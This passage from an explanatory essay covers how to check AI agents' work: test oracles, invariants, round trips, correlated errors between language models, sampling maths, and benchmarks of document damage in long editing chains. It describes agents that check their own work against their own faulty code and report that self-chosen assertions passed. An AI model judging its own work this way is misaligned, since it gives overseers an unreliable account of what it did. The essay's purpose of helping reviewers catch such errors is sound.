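| The wrong value looks normal | An inflated count from an API | A wider view: related counts or an independent source |

A new case can sometimes also expose a masked error, as when the tester of the small program tries 4 instead of 5. But a closer look at the results won't reveal a fault that was not activated, because every value in them is correct.

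When a check misses an error, the passing result doesn't show whether the error was never activated or was masked. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) could tell the two apart only by comparing internal states with a correct version. Of the five planted errors their checks had missed, three were never activated and two were masked. A reviewer of real work seldom has a correct version, so it makes sense to vary the cases and also inspect intermediate results. A few cases with unusual features, followed through their intermediate results, will usually be more useful than many ordinary cases judged by the final answer. The most useful intermediate results to save are those from just before the agent reduces a lot of data to a little, such as the rows behind a total or the averages behind a ranking.

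## What the work is compared with: test oracles

Saving the rows behind a total helps only if someone has a test oracle, a way to tell whether those rows are right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field up to 2012 by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which people write because they don't already know the answer.

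Much of the work that people give to agents has no known answer to check against. Someone who asks an agent how many customers left last year, for example, doesn't know the number. The reviewer therefore has to compare the work with something else, and that choice decides which errors the check can reveal.

### What a pass means

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) sets out a formal model in which the tester chooses an oracle as well as the tests. Earlier theory had assumed that each testing system came with a single oracle. In the new model, an oracle is a predicate, which is true or false for each pair of a test and a program. *o(t, p)* means that the oracle passes program *p* on test *t*, and *corr(t, p, s)* means that *p* behaves correctly on that test according to *s*. The true specification, *s*, is what the user actually wants, which may differ from what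 anyone wrote down.

An oracle is sound if a pass means that the case is right:

*o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p, s)*

It is complete if a right case always passes:

*corr(t, p, s) ⇒ o(t, p)*

A perfect oracle is both sound and complete. An unsound oracle lets errors through, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. Either property is of little use alone. An oracle that passes everything is complete because it never rejects a right answer, but it catches no errors. In an everyday example of incompleteness from Staats and colleagues, the expected value is 1⅓ and the program returns 1.3334, so the test fails although the answer is precise enough for its purpose.

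Testers usually aim for completeness, but Staats and colleagues observe that oracles are rarely sound, partly because most cover only part of the program's state. If a screen shows only names and email addresses, a correct copy of the database looks the same as one with wrong phone numbers, so a reviewer who passes the first must also pass the second.

The 300 wrong phone numbers in the customer example cause the same problem, even though the reviewer can see them. If the new record for Maria Jones contains the number 07700 900123, it looks the same whether the number is hers or a stranger's. A reviewer who has only that record can't tell whose number it is, however carefully they read it.

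A reviewer who sees the old record next to the new one can tell the two cases apart, because the numbers match in only one of them. The new system has 300 wrong numbers among its 99,600 records, so a random sample of 200 has about a 45% chance of including at least one. Comparing the sampled records with the old system therefore raises the chance of detection from practically zero to about 45% with the same sample size.

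This comparison can miss errors that are in both systems. If Maria changed her number years ago and nobody updated the old system, both records are wrong but they match. The comparison reliably tests whether the agent copied the number, but not whether anyone can reach Maria on it. An exact comparison will also reject every correct record if only the new system stores numbers in international format, so the reviewer has to remove the formatting before comparing.

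### Judging the tests and the oracle together

Staats and colleagues use a very short program to show that nobody can judge a set of tests without specifying the oracle. In each round, the program should output the number it received in the previous round, or zero in the first. It does this by outputting a stored number and then storing the new one. A faulty version doubles each number before storing it. The possible inputs are the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50.

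| Tests | Chance of detection if the oracle covers the output only | Chance if it also covers the stored number |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 possible one-round tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-round test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

In a one-round test, the output is always zero, which is correct, and the doubled number is still in storage when the test ends. A tester who checks only the output could therefore run every possible one-round test without finding the fault. A single two-round test would almost certainly expose it, because the fault stays hidden only if the first input is zero. But if the tester also checks the stored number, the 100 short tests are better, because they are certain to include a nonzero input.

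Whether checking the stored number helps also depends on the program. If the doubling happened in the output step instead, the stored number would always be right, and checking it would add nothing.

In this example, the tester can run the program for longer or look inside it sooner. Staats and colleagues point out that doing either makes the other less useful, because once an error has reached the output, the tester can see it without looking inside. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's work can follow a few cases through to the invoices and letters that depend on them, or inspect the intermediate data, and may not need to do both to find the same error.

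Checking more of the state never makes an oracle weaker, provided the oracle stays complete. For example, adding the phone number to a comparison of names can reveal more errors without hiding any. However, the larger comparison takes more work, and it raises false alarms if it rejects values that are legitimately different.

### Where the verdict gets its authority

Barr and colleagues group oracles by where their information comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal description of what the system should do. For the customer transfer, this could be a rule that every customer number in the old system appears exactly once in the new one, with the same phone number. Few people write such rules for an agent, and Barr and colleagues note that formal specifications go out of date quickly.

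A derived oracle comes from other evidence, such as documentation, records of earlier runs or a previous version, like the old customer records. A previous version is a good oracle only for things that should stay the same. If the user asks an agent to correct 500 addresses, a comparison with the old addresses will flag all 500 corrections, and someone has to decide whether each one is right.

Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the task because they rely on facts that hold for nearly all programs, such as that a crash is a fault. A silent destructive error, by definition, causes no crash or alarm, so these oracles can't detect it. Most people who use agents have an implicit oracle without setting one up, because they can see whether the work ran without errors.

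If none of these is available, a person has to judge the result from what they know. The reviewer who read the 200 records was a human oracle in this sense.

Language models can also write oracles or act as them, which makes it harder to know what a verdict is based on. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of such oracles and asked what someone would cite to defend a pass or a fail. A rule that every phone number must have 11 digits looks the same whether it came from the company's data standard or a model guessed it. The table gives the main source of authority in each study and a matching example from the customer transfer.

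| Main source of authority | Studies | Equivalent in the customer transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of the intended behaviour | 35 | The user's instructions |
| The existing code or its tests | 17 | The agent's own transfer script |
| The model's own knowledge | 17 | A model's idea of a normal customer record |
| Criteria supplied by a person | 7 | The reviewer's list of things to look for |
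| A separate implementation | 5 | A second transfer with a different tool |
| An earlier version | 2 | The records in the old system |
| Crashes or malformed output | 0 | An error message during the transfer |

In 42 of the studies, the oracle needed no specification. That is convenient because most software has none, but it leaves less to support the verdict if someone disputes it. The phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how a check reaches a verdict but gives no reason to trust it. The model's verdict is much better supported when it compares each record with the old system than when it is asked whether the records look right.

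Agents often test their own work, so the second row of the table deserves particular suspicion. An oracle that takes its expected results from the existing code can catch later changes to the code but not a mistake that is already there. If an agent reads its transfer script to work out the expected result, and the script skips names with accented letters, the expected result will also omit those customers and the test will pass.

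The review also found that 38 studies reported oracles too weak to catch the errors they should, while 11 reported oracles so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. In the terms above, researchers report unsoundness more often than incompleteness. Mughal and Bilal caution that how often studies report a problem may not match how often it happens.

### Counts and control totals

Some checks need no right answer for any individual case. The simplest is to count the records. The old system has 100,000 customers and the new one has 99,600, so at least 400 are missing. A program can count every record in seconds, so the reviewer doesn't need a sample.

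A count can miss errors that offset each other. If the agent lost 400 customers and copied 400 others twice, both systems would have 100,000 records and the check would pass. Counting distinct customer numbers would expose this, because the new system would have only 99,600. But that count would still miss 400 lost customers offset by 400 invented ones.

Counting by group gives errors fewer chances to offset each other and shows the reviewer where to look. In this example, counting the customers whose names contain unusual characters would give 2,000 in the old system and 1,600 in the new one.

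A control total is the sum of a field, such as every customer's balance, calculated in both places. Accountants sometimes add up numbers whose sum is meaningless, such as account numbers, because the two sums should still agree. Control totals can reveal a changed value that a count would miss, unless another change offsets it.

Totals also can't detect swaps. Suppose the 300 phone numbers are wrong because the agent shuffled them among those 300 customers. The new system would then contain the same phone numbers as the old one, so every count or total of that column would match. A total of one column doesn't show which number belongs to which customer. To check that, a program has to compare the phone number stored under each customer number in both systems. It can do this for all 99,600 records, which is better than having a person compare 200.

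### Invariants

An invariant is a rule that must hold whatever the right answer is. For example, every order in a database should belong to a customer who exists. If the agent moved the orders as well as the customers, the lost customers' orders now refer to customers who aren't in the database. Checking this rule in the new system would reveal many of the 400 losses, even if someone had already switched off the old system. It would not reveal lost customers who had never ordered anything, or an order that the agent had assigned to the wrong existing customer.

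The 11-digit rule for phone numbers is also an invariant, and all 300 wrong numbers satisfy it. A rule that no two customers may share a number would catch a number the agent had copied from one customer to another, because it would appear twice. It wouldn't catch a swap of two customers' numbers, and it would raise false alarms for couples who share a landline.

Programmers write invariants into their code as assertions, which stop the program or report a fault when a condition is false. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested that the developer write the assertions and a separate tester check them. An agent that chooses its own assertions and reports that they all passed is acting as both developer and tester.

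Software can also infer invariants from data. Daikon, for example, runs a program many times, starts with a long list of possible rules and keeps the ones that no run has broken. This is useful when the earlier runs were sound, but if someone applies it to an agent's damaged output, the damage will help to define what counts as normal. People don't reliably recognize the incorrect rules, either. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment on Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon proposed.

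### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation connects the results of two or more runs. A tester who doesn't know what *e* to the power of 0.3 is can still check that *e*^0.3 × *e*^−0.3 = 1. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how many liver samples a catalogue holds can check that the human and non-human ones add up to the total, as Dip and colleagues did. For the customer transfer, a reviewer could run the agent's script on the same records in a different order. The order shouldn't matter, so any difference in the results is an error. But if the script can't handle accented letters, it will lose the same customers both times, and this check will miss the error.

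Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023), in *Retromorphic Testing*, give a mathematical example of a fault that survives a valid relation. The program calculates a discrete Fourier transform, which turns a series of *N* measurements into a series of frequencies:

*X_k = Σ x_n · exp(−2πi·kn/N)*

Here *n* runs from 0 to *N* − 1, and *i* is the square root of −1. Adding 1 to the first measurement, *x₀*, should add 1 to every *X_k*. In the faulty program, someone has typed 1 instead of 2 in the exponent. For the measurements 1, 0, 1, 0, the second frequency should be 0, but the faulty program gives a result whose real part is 1. When the tester adds 1 to the first measurement, the real part rises to 2 and the imaginary part stays the same. The result has therefore gone up by 1, as the relation requires, so the test passes.

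For the first measurement, *n* is 0, so the whole exponent is 0 and the mistyped number has no effect. This relation therefore cannot reveal the fault with any series of measurements, so testing more inputs would not help. A different relation, which changed the second measurement, could reveal it. A reviewer who uses metamorphic relations should try several that involve different parts of the work.

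### Round trips

A round trip applies a change, reverses it and compares the result with the original, so the reviewer doesn't need a separate answer key. Yu and colleagues use one to catch the Fourier fault, because running the inverse transform on the faulty frequencies doesn't give back the original measurements. Laban and colleagues used round trips to measure damage to documents.

In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, a faulty program splits the number 12 into the prime factors 2, 2 and 2. Multiplying them gives 8, so the tester knows that something is wrong. But a program that returned 12 unchanged would pass, because the product of its output is still 12. Likewise, if a user asks an agent to convert a file's dates to another format and back, and it leaves the file alone both times, the final file still matches the original. The reviewer also has to check that the version after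 the first conversion differs from the original and is in the requested format.

A round trip can also pass when the return step reverses the first step's mistake. Suppose the agent writes "José" to the new system using the wrong character encoding, so staff see "JosÃ©". If the return step uses the same wrong encoding, it turns the name back into "José". The returned name matches the original, but every letter sent to José from the new system misspells his name. Using a different tool for the return step makes this less likely.

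When a round trip fails, the reviewer still has to find out which direction caused the failure. Some correct work can't pass this check. Nobody can recover a full report from its summary, so a difference between the original report and the reconstructed one is not evidence of an error in the summary.

### A second solution

Reviewers can also have someone else do the same work and compare the results. Davis and Weyuker called a second program written for this purpose a "pseudo-oracle". According to Patel and Hierons (2018) in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, the second program needs to do only the part of the task being tested, and the comparison works even when nobody can predict the output. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both may still contain the same mistake.

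Agreement between two solutions is weaker evidence that they are correct if they often go wrong together. In the 1980s, some engineers argued that testers of safety-critical software could write two versions and accept any output both versions agreed on. They assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

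Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested extensively.

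Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of the tests. Given how often each program failed on its own, independent failures would have produced only about 126 tests on which two or more programs failed.

Some of the mistakes were easy for more than one programmer to make. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at a chosen point is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder than others, so that different people make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification,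 which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

The result shows that multiplying the failure rates of separate solutions can make their agreement look much more reliable than it is. It comes from one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five coding agents running a total of 23 models. They gave the agents the original specification and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

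Most of the failures involved two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the circle through all three can be enormous, while the smallest one is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent the mistake. In more than half of the pairs of programs from different agents where both had failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

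A majority vote among three programs still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting works well against one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found much the same across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share dropped below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt, so asking the same model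 again in different words is a poor substitute for using a different model.

The pattern also appears outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models tested are now old, but the link with accuracy suggests that progress alone won't remove the problem.

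*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

For example, suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, and a reviewer compares its answers with those of a second model that is also wrong on 20% of the questions. If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would be wrong on about four of the agent's 20 errors. Choosing at random among three wrong options, it would match the agent on one or two of those, so the reveal rate would be about 93%. Now suppose the second model is just as accurate overall but is wrong on 12 of the agent's 20 errors (an invented figure), and picks the same wrong answer as the agent in 60% of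 those cases. It would then match about seven of the agent's errors, and the reveal rate would be 64%.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a similar measure. Among the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures how often both give the same wrong answer. Comparing the two models' answers would miss exactly these errors, so this measure is more useful than accuracy alone for choosing a second model to check an agent.

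Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because each offers only a few wrong answers. Two agents that make unrelated mistakes in a table of 300 figures are unlikely to produce the same table. But if both misread the same ambiguous instruction or use the same faulty tool, their tables may well match.

Disagreement between solutions is more informative than agreement. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, including some that the majority got wrong. Taking the majority answer discards those correct minority answers. A reviewer with limited time can instead examine the cases where the solutions differ, because at least one of them must be wrong.

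Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers deliberately build in diversity: they work out how several components might fail together and change the design to make that less likely. A reviewer can choose a second solution the same way. If another agent repeats the customer transfer with the same import tool, it will probably lose the same 400 customers, and the two results will agree. The billing department's customer list never went through that tool, so it would be a better comparison, even if it is a little out of date.

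## How many cases must be checked, and what a clean sample shows

A reviewer with the right pool and a good oracle can still miss an error if none of the items they pick is affected. A larger sample makes this less likely.

### The chance of finding at least one error

Let *p* be the share of the pool that the error affects and *r* the reveal rate. One randomly chosen item shows the error with probability *pr*, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong with probability 1 − *pr*. If the reviewer checks *n* items and the results are independent, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in any of them is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. The chance of finding the error at least once is everything else:

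*P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ*

In the customer example, the old list has 100,000 names and the agent lost 400 of them, so *p* is 0.004. Looking up a name in the new system shows whether the customer is there, so *r* is practically 1. For 200 names the formula gives 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, which is the 55% mentioned earlier.

To find out how many names would give a chosen chance of detection, *C*, the reviewer can turn the formula round:

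*n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − pr)*

The reviewer must check 748 names to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing customer. If they notice only half of the missing customers in the sample, perhaps because they sometimes accept a similar name as a match, *r* is 0.5 and the number doubles to 1,497. When errors are rare, doubling the reveal rate helps about as much as doubling the sample, and it often takes less work. If *r* is zero, the chance of detection is zero for any *n*.

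The formula assumes that each check has the same chance of success and that its result is independent of the others. Selecting items at random doesn't make the reviewer's mistakes independent. Suppose two reviewers each have a reveal rate of one half. The first gets tired and overlooks about half of the missing customers, more or less at random. With 1,497 names, this reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The second will notice every loss if they know that José Pérez and Jose Perez are different customers and none if they don't, and we don't know which is the case. Their chance of detection is just under 50% with 1,497 names, and no larger sample can raise it above 50%.

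Reviewers also don't normally check the same item twice, so each draw slightly changes what is left in the pool. This hardly matters in a large pool, where a 95% chance of finding a lost customer requires checking 745 names without repeats instead of 748. In a small pool, the difference is worth calculating. If an agent damaged 5 files in a folder of 100 and the reviewer opens 40 different ones, the formula gives an 87% chance of finding damage, but the true chance is 93%. Statisticians commonly ignore the difference if the sample is less than about 5% of the pool.

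Random sampling is almost useless for finding a single missing record, however important. If the agent had lost only one customer out of 100,000, a sample of 200 names would have a 0.2% chance of including that customer. To have a 95% chance, a reviewer would have to sample 95,000 names.

### The rule of three

Usually the reviewer doesn't know *p* and has only the result of the check. Suppose they inspect *n* items and find nothing wrong. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

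*(1 − pr)ⁿ = 0.05*

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for a reasonably large sample the solution is *pr* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 200 clean records it gives 1.5%. The new system in the example has 99,600 records, so a clean sample of 200 is compatible with almost 1,500 bad ones.

The rule sets a limit on *pr*, and the reviewer wants to know *p*. To get it, they have to divide by the reveal rate:

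| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate if *r* = 1 | If *r* = 0.5 | If *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% | None |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3% | None |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | None |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | None |

Each kind of error has its own reveal rate, so one clean sample can support a different limit for each kind. The 200 clean records support a limit close to 1.5% for garbled names, but they support no limit for wrong phone numbers.

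"95% confidence" describes the method: if the true rate were 1.5% or more, a sample of 200 would come out clean at most one time in 20. It does not mean a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit, though people often read it that way. That probability also depends on how likely a high rate was before the sample, so an agent with a history of losing records warrants more caution than the rule alone suggests.

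The rule also applies only to samples with no errors. If a reviewer finds one bad record in 200, correcting it doesn't make the sample clean. The upper limit is then about 2.4%, and the reviewer knows that the agent makes this kind of mistake.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

A limit of 1.5% may be good enough for a mailing list, but some work needs a much lower one. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper about systems such as aircraft controls. A typical target for these systems is less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at the same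 time.

Butler and Finelli argued that engineers can't avoid the long test by combining several less reliable programs. If each of two programs fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli pointed out that this figure depends entirely on the programs failing independently, which a tester could confirm only by measuring how often they fail together. That is as hard as the original problem. Knight and Leveson's results had already cast doubt on the independence assumption.

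The replies mostly accept the arithmetic and look for other evidence to add to the tests. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who reached much the same conclusion about testing in 1993, put the problem in Bayesian terms. Someone who starts with almost no information and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To be more confident, they need evidence from outside the test.

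One possible reason is that the program may have no faults at all, an idea that Littlewood later developed with John Rushby. If the program is simple enough to analyse or prove correct, a reviewer can give some probability to its being perfect and let the tests raise it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a transfer script is faultless, and otherwise it damages 1% of records in a way the check always reveals. After 200 clean records, the probability that it is faultless rises to 88%:

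*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.88*

But if the possible fault damages only one record in 10,000, the same clean sample raises the probability from 50% to 50.5%. If the check cannot detect the fault, the probability stays at 50%. The reply is sound, but its conclusion depends on the starting probability, which somebody has to justify. That probability is easier to justify for a short script that a person can read than for the language model that wrote it.

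There is also a way round the problem for work that is already finished. Butler and Finelli were concerned with a system's future behaviour, which nobody can inspect. The customer transfer is over, so a program can compare every record, which leaves no sampling risk.

Someone who wants to trust an agent with the next job might want evidence that it destroys data in fewer than one task in 10,000. To support that claim, they would have to check about 30,000 tasks for destroyed data anywhere the agent could reach, and find none. By the time they finished, the developer might well have replaced the model.

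### Errors that come in clusters

The 400 lost customers all have unusual names, so the losses are clustered. Clustering does not affect a reviewer who draws 200 names at random from the whole list, because each name drawn still has the same chance of being a lost one. The chance of finding at least one lost customer this way is 55%. But suppose the 400 were next to each other in the old list, and the reviewer looked up 200 consecutive names from a random starting point. The chance would then be only 0.6%. Reviewers take this kind of sample when they open one folder or scroll through one page of results.

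Clustering causes more trouble when the reviewer wants to judge the agent and not just one job. For example, an agent might do 98% of its jobs perfectly and lose a fifth of the items in each of the others. On average it loses 0.4% of items, the same share as in the customer example. A reviewer who checks one item from each of 748 jobs has a 95% chance of finding a loss, but one who checks 748 items from a single large job has only a 2% chance, because only 2% of jobs have any losses to find.

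Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If a reviewer checks *m* items from each job and *n* items in total:

*effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Here *ρ* measures how alike the items from one job are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different jobs, and 1 if they are either all correct or all wrong. For the imaginary agent *ρ* is about 0.2, so 748 items from one job give about as much information as five independent ones. Putting *n* = 5 into the detection formula gives 2% again.

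Some research on editing accounts for errors that cluster within a document. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a model that changes a fact in a scientific manuscript also updates the other statements that depend on it. The hard part of the test has 461 such statements, but they come from only 89 manuscripts, and a model that misunderstands a manuscript may well get several of its statements wrong. The best model beat simple find-and-replace by 70.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 63.3 to 77.5 points. The researchers calculated that interval by resampling whole manuscripts, rather than individual statements, 2,000 times. Reviewers of agents' work can likewise report how many jobs they checked, as well as how many items.

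An average error rate can also hide how bad the worst case is. Suppose two agents each lose one record in a thousand on average, and every job has 1,000 records. The first agent loses one record in every job, while the second loses every record in one job out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Someone who inspects 50 complete jobs will find a loss by the first agent in every job, but has only about a 5% chance of seeing any loss by the second. The second agent would look better in most spot checks, though many users would rather lose one record from each job than an entire database.

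### Large failures in long editing jobs

The document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, which Microsoft Research released in April 2026, recorded when the damage happened as well as how much. They tested 19 language models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, Python code, crystallography and music notation.

Each test pairs a document of about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) with five to ten reversible editing tasks. One task might split a list of expenses by category, and its reverse would merge the parts again. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the sections, the model has to save that information in a separate file so the edit can be undone.

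The model carries out the instruction in one session and the reverse in another, with no memory of the first. Irrelevant files accompany the document, as they might in an office. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, a perfect model would return the original document. Each field has its own program, which splits the result into elements such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients and scores it against the original, so that a model isn't penalised for harmless changes in layout.

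The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about a quarter of the content on average. Laban and colleagues also looked at individual runs and counted any score drop of at least 10 points in one round trip as a large failure.

| Model | Runs with a large failure after 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | Share of all loss due to large failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
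| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT 4o | 77.2% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

Across all 19 models, the share in the last column ranges from 81% to 97%, so few documents have a loss close to the average. With GPT 5.4, 55.2% of runs had a large failure. These failures accounted for an average loss of 26.4 points across all runs, or about 48 points per affected run.

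A user who checked only the first edit, however carefully, would have missed most of the serious damage. Of the GPT 5.4 runs that eventually had a large failure, three quarters had not yet had one after the first round trip. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was more than four fifths.

Treating round trips as independent overestimates how many of these runs had a large failure. If each of GPT 5.4's ten round trips had carried the same 13.9% risk as the first, independently of the others, 78% of runs would have had a large failure. The actual share was 55%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the predicted share was 77% and the actual share was 50%. The failures were probably concentrated in some of the documents. Repetition may also have reduced failures, because the tasks started to repeat after five to ten round trips. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 scored 87 after doing one task and its reverse ten times, but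 67 when the tasks varied.

Conditions also made a large difference. GPT 5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens but 60% of those with 10,000, so a clean sample of short documents is weak evidence about long ones. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, the score fell to 58.7 and was still falling, although more slowly.

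The experiment's limits affect how far these numbers apply to ordinary work. Every task had to be reversible, which ruled out summarising a report or improving its style. In about one step in six, the model carried out only part of the instruction, which probably made the reversal easier and the scores too high. On the other hand, the scores may be too low because no user was there to notice a problem and ask for a correction.

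Giving the models basic tools did not help. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 when it could run code and write files, compared with 71.5 without. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial products can reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised software. It also reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python files, compared with 19% to 34% across all fields for the strong models. This is a fair reason not to use 25% as a forecast for any particular product. The average also hides large differences between fields, so a user who has had good results with code shouldn't assume the same for a ledger or a recipe.

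Developers have since replaced all the leading models in the experiment, and the newer ones probably lose less, but long chains of edits still reduce quality. *MT-Web2Code* (August 2026) tested 13 coding agents on series of changes to web pages. The agents did about equally well throughout a series when each change started from a correct version of the page, but quality fell substantially over the series when each change started from the agent's own previous version. To find out how an agent will do in a long job, a reviewer therefore has to sample complete long jobs, because checking single edits on clean files, however many, would miss the errors that build up from one edit to the next.

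## Coverage criteria: listing what the checks must exercise

A random sample of 200 customers from the old system will include about four with unusual names, and perhaps none whose transfer broke off halfway. The reviewer could decide in advance that the check must include both kinds. A coverage criterion is a rule like this that lists what a set of checks must exercise, such as every line of a program or every type of customer. Coverage is the share of that list the checks have exercised.

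Programmers use coverage mainly to decide when they have tested enough. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, stress that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. In aviation software, their field, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test may be missing, or the program may do something nobody asked for.

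### From weak to strong on one line of code

Suppose an agent writes a script to clear out old accounts. The script should delete an account only if the customer has closed it and paid what they owe:

*if closed and paid: delete the account*

The table compares this rule with three faulty versions.

| Account | Closed and paid (correct) | Closed or paid | Closed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, paid | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete |
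| Closed, unpaid | Keep | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| Open, paid | Keep | Delete | Keep | Delete |
| Open, unpaid | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every line at least once. A single closed, paid account is enough, because it makes the script reach the delete command. All four versions delete that account, so the test gives the same result for each.

Branch coverage, also known as decision coverage, requires the whole condition to be true in one test and false in another. The tester might add an open account with an unpaid balance, which all four versions keep. Branch coverage is now complete, but the script could still be deleting the account of every active customer who has paid their bill.

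Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. The tester starts with the closed, paid account, which the script deletes, then changes one condition at a time to get a closed, unpaid account and an open, paid one. The script should keep both. These three tests expose all three faulty versions.

MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. With two conditions, MC/DC can save one test. With 36, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne software with expressions containing that many conditions, and the aviation guidance of the time required MC/DC for the most critical programs.

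Even MC/DC can miss a wrong threshold. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a program that should respond when the altitude is above 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program that responds above 500 would also pass them, as would one that responds above 30,000. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would catch either error. Similarly, if an agent must delete records more than seven years old, checking a one-year-old record and a 20-year-old one won't reveal that it used a five-year cutoff instead.

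Structural criteria like these also can't reveal missing code. If the transfer script has no step for accented letters, tests can run every line without including an accented name. The reviewer therefore needs a list of inputs to test as well.

### Classes of input and pairs of features

In input-space partitioning, the tester divides the possible cases into classes that the program should treat alike and checks at least one case from each. The classes can come from the requirements, the code or a programmer's suspicions, as Hamlet and Taylor (1990) explain in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. One case per class is enough only if all the cases in the class succeed or fail together. The customers with unusual names don't meet this condition. The agent lost only one in five of them, so a reviewer who looks up just one has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

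Some errors occur only when two features are combined. An agent might handle both accented names and repeated requests correctly, but create a second customer when someone sends a request with an accented name twice. Combinatorial coverage requires the checks to include every combination of a chosen number of features. When that number is two, it is called pairwise coverage.

Take four features of an agent's database work, each with three possible values. They allow 81 combinations, but nine cases are enough to include every pair of values:

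| Case | Kind of record | Action | State of the target | Interruption or retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain name | Add | Absent | None |
| 2 | Plain name | Update | Present | Stopped halfway |
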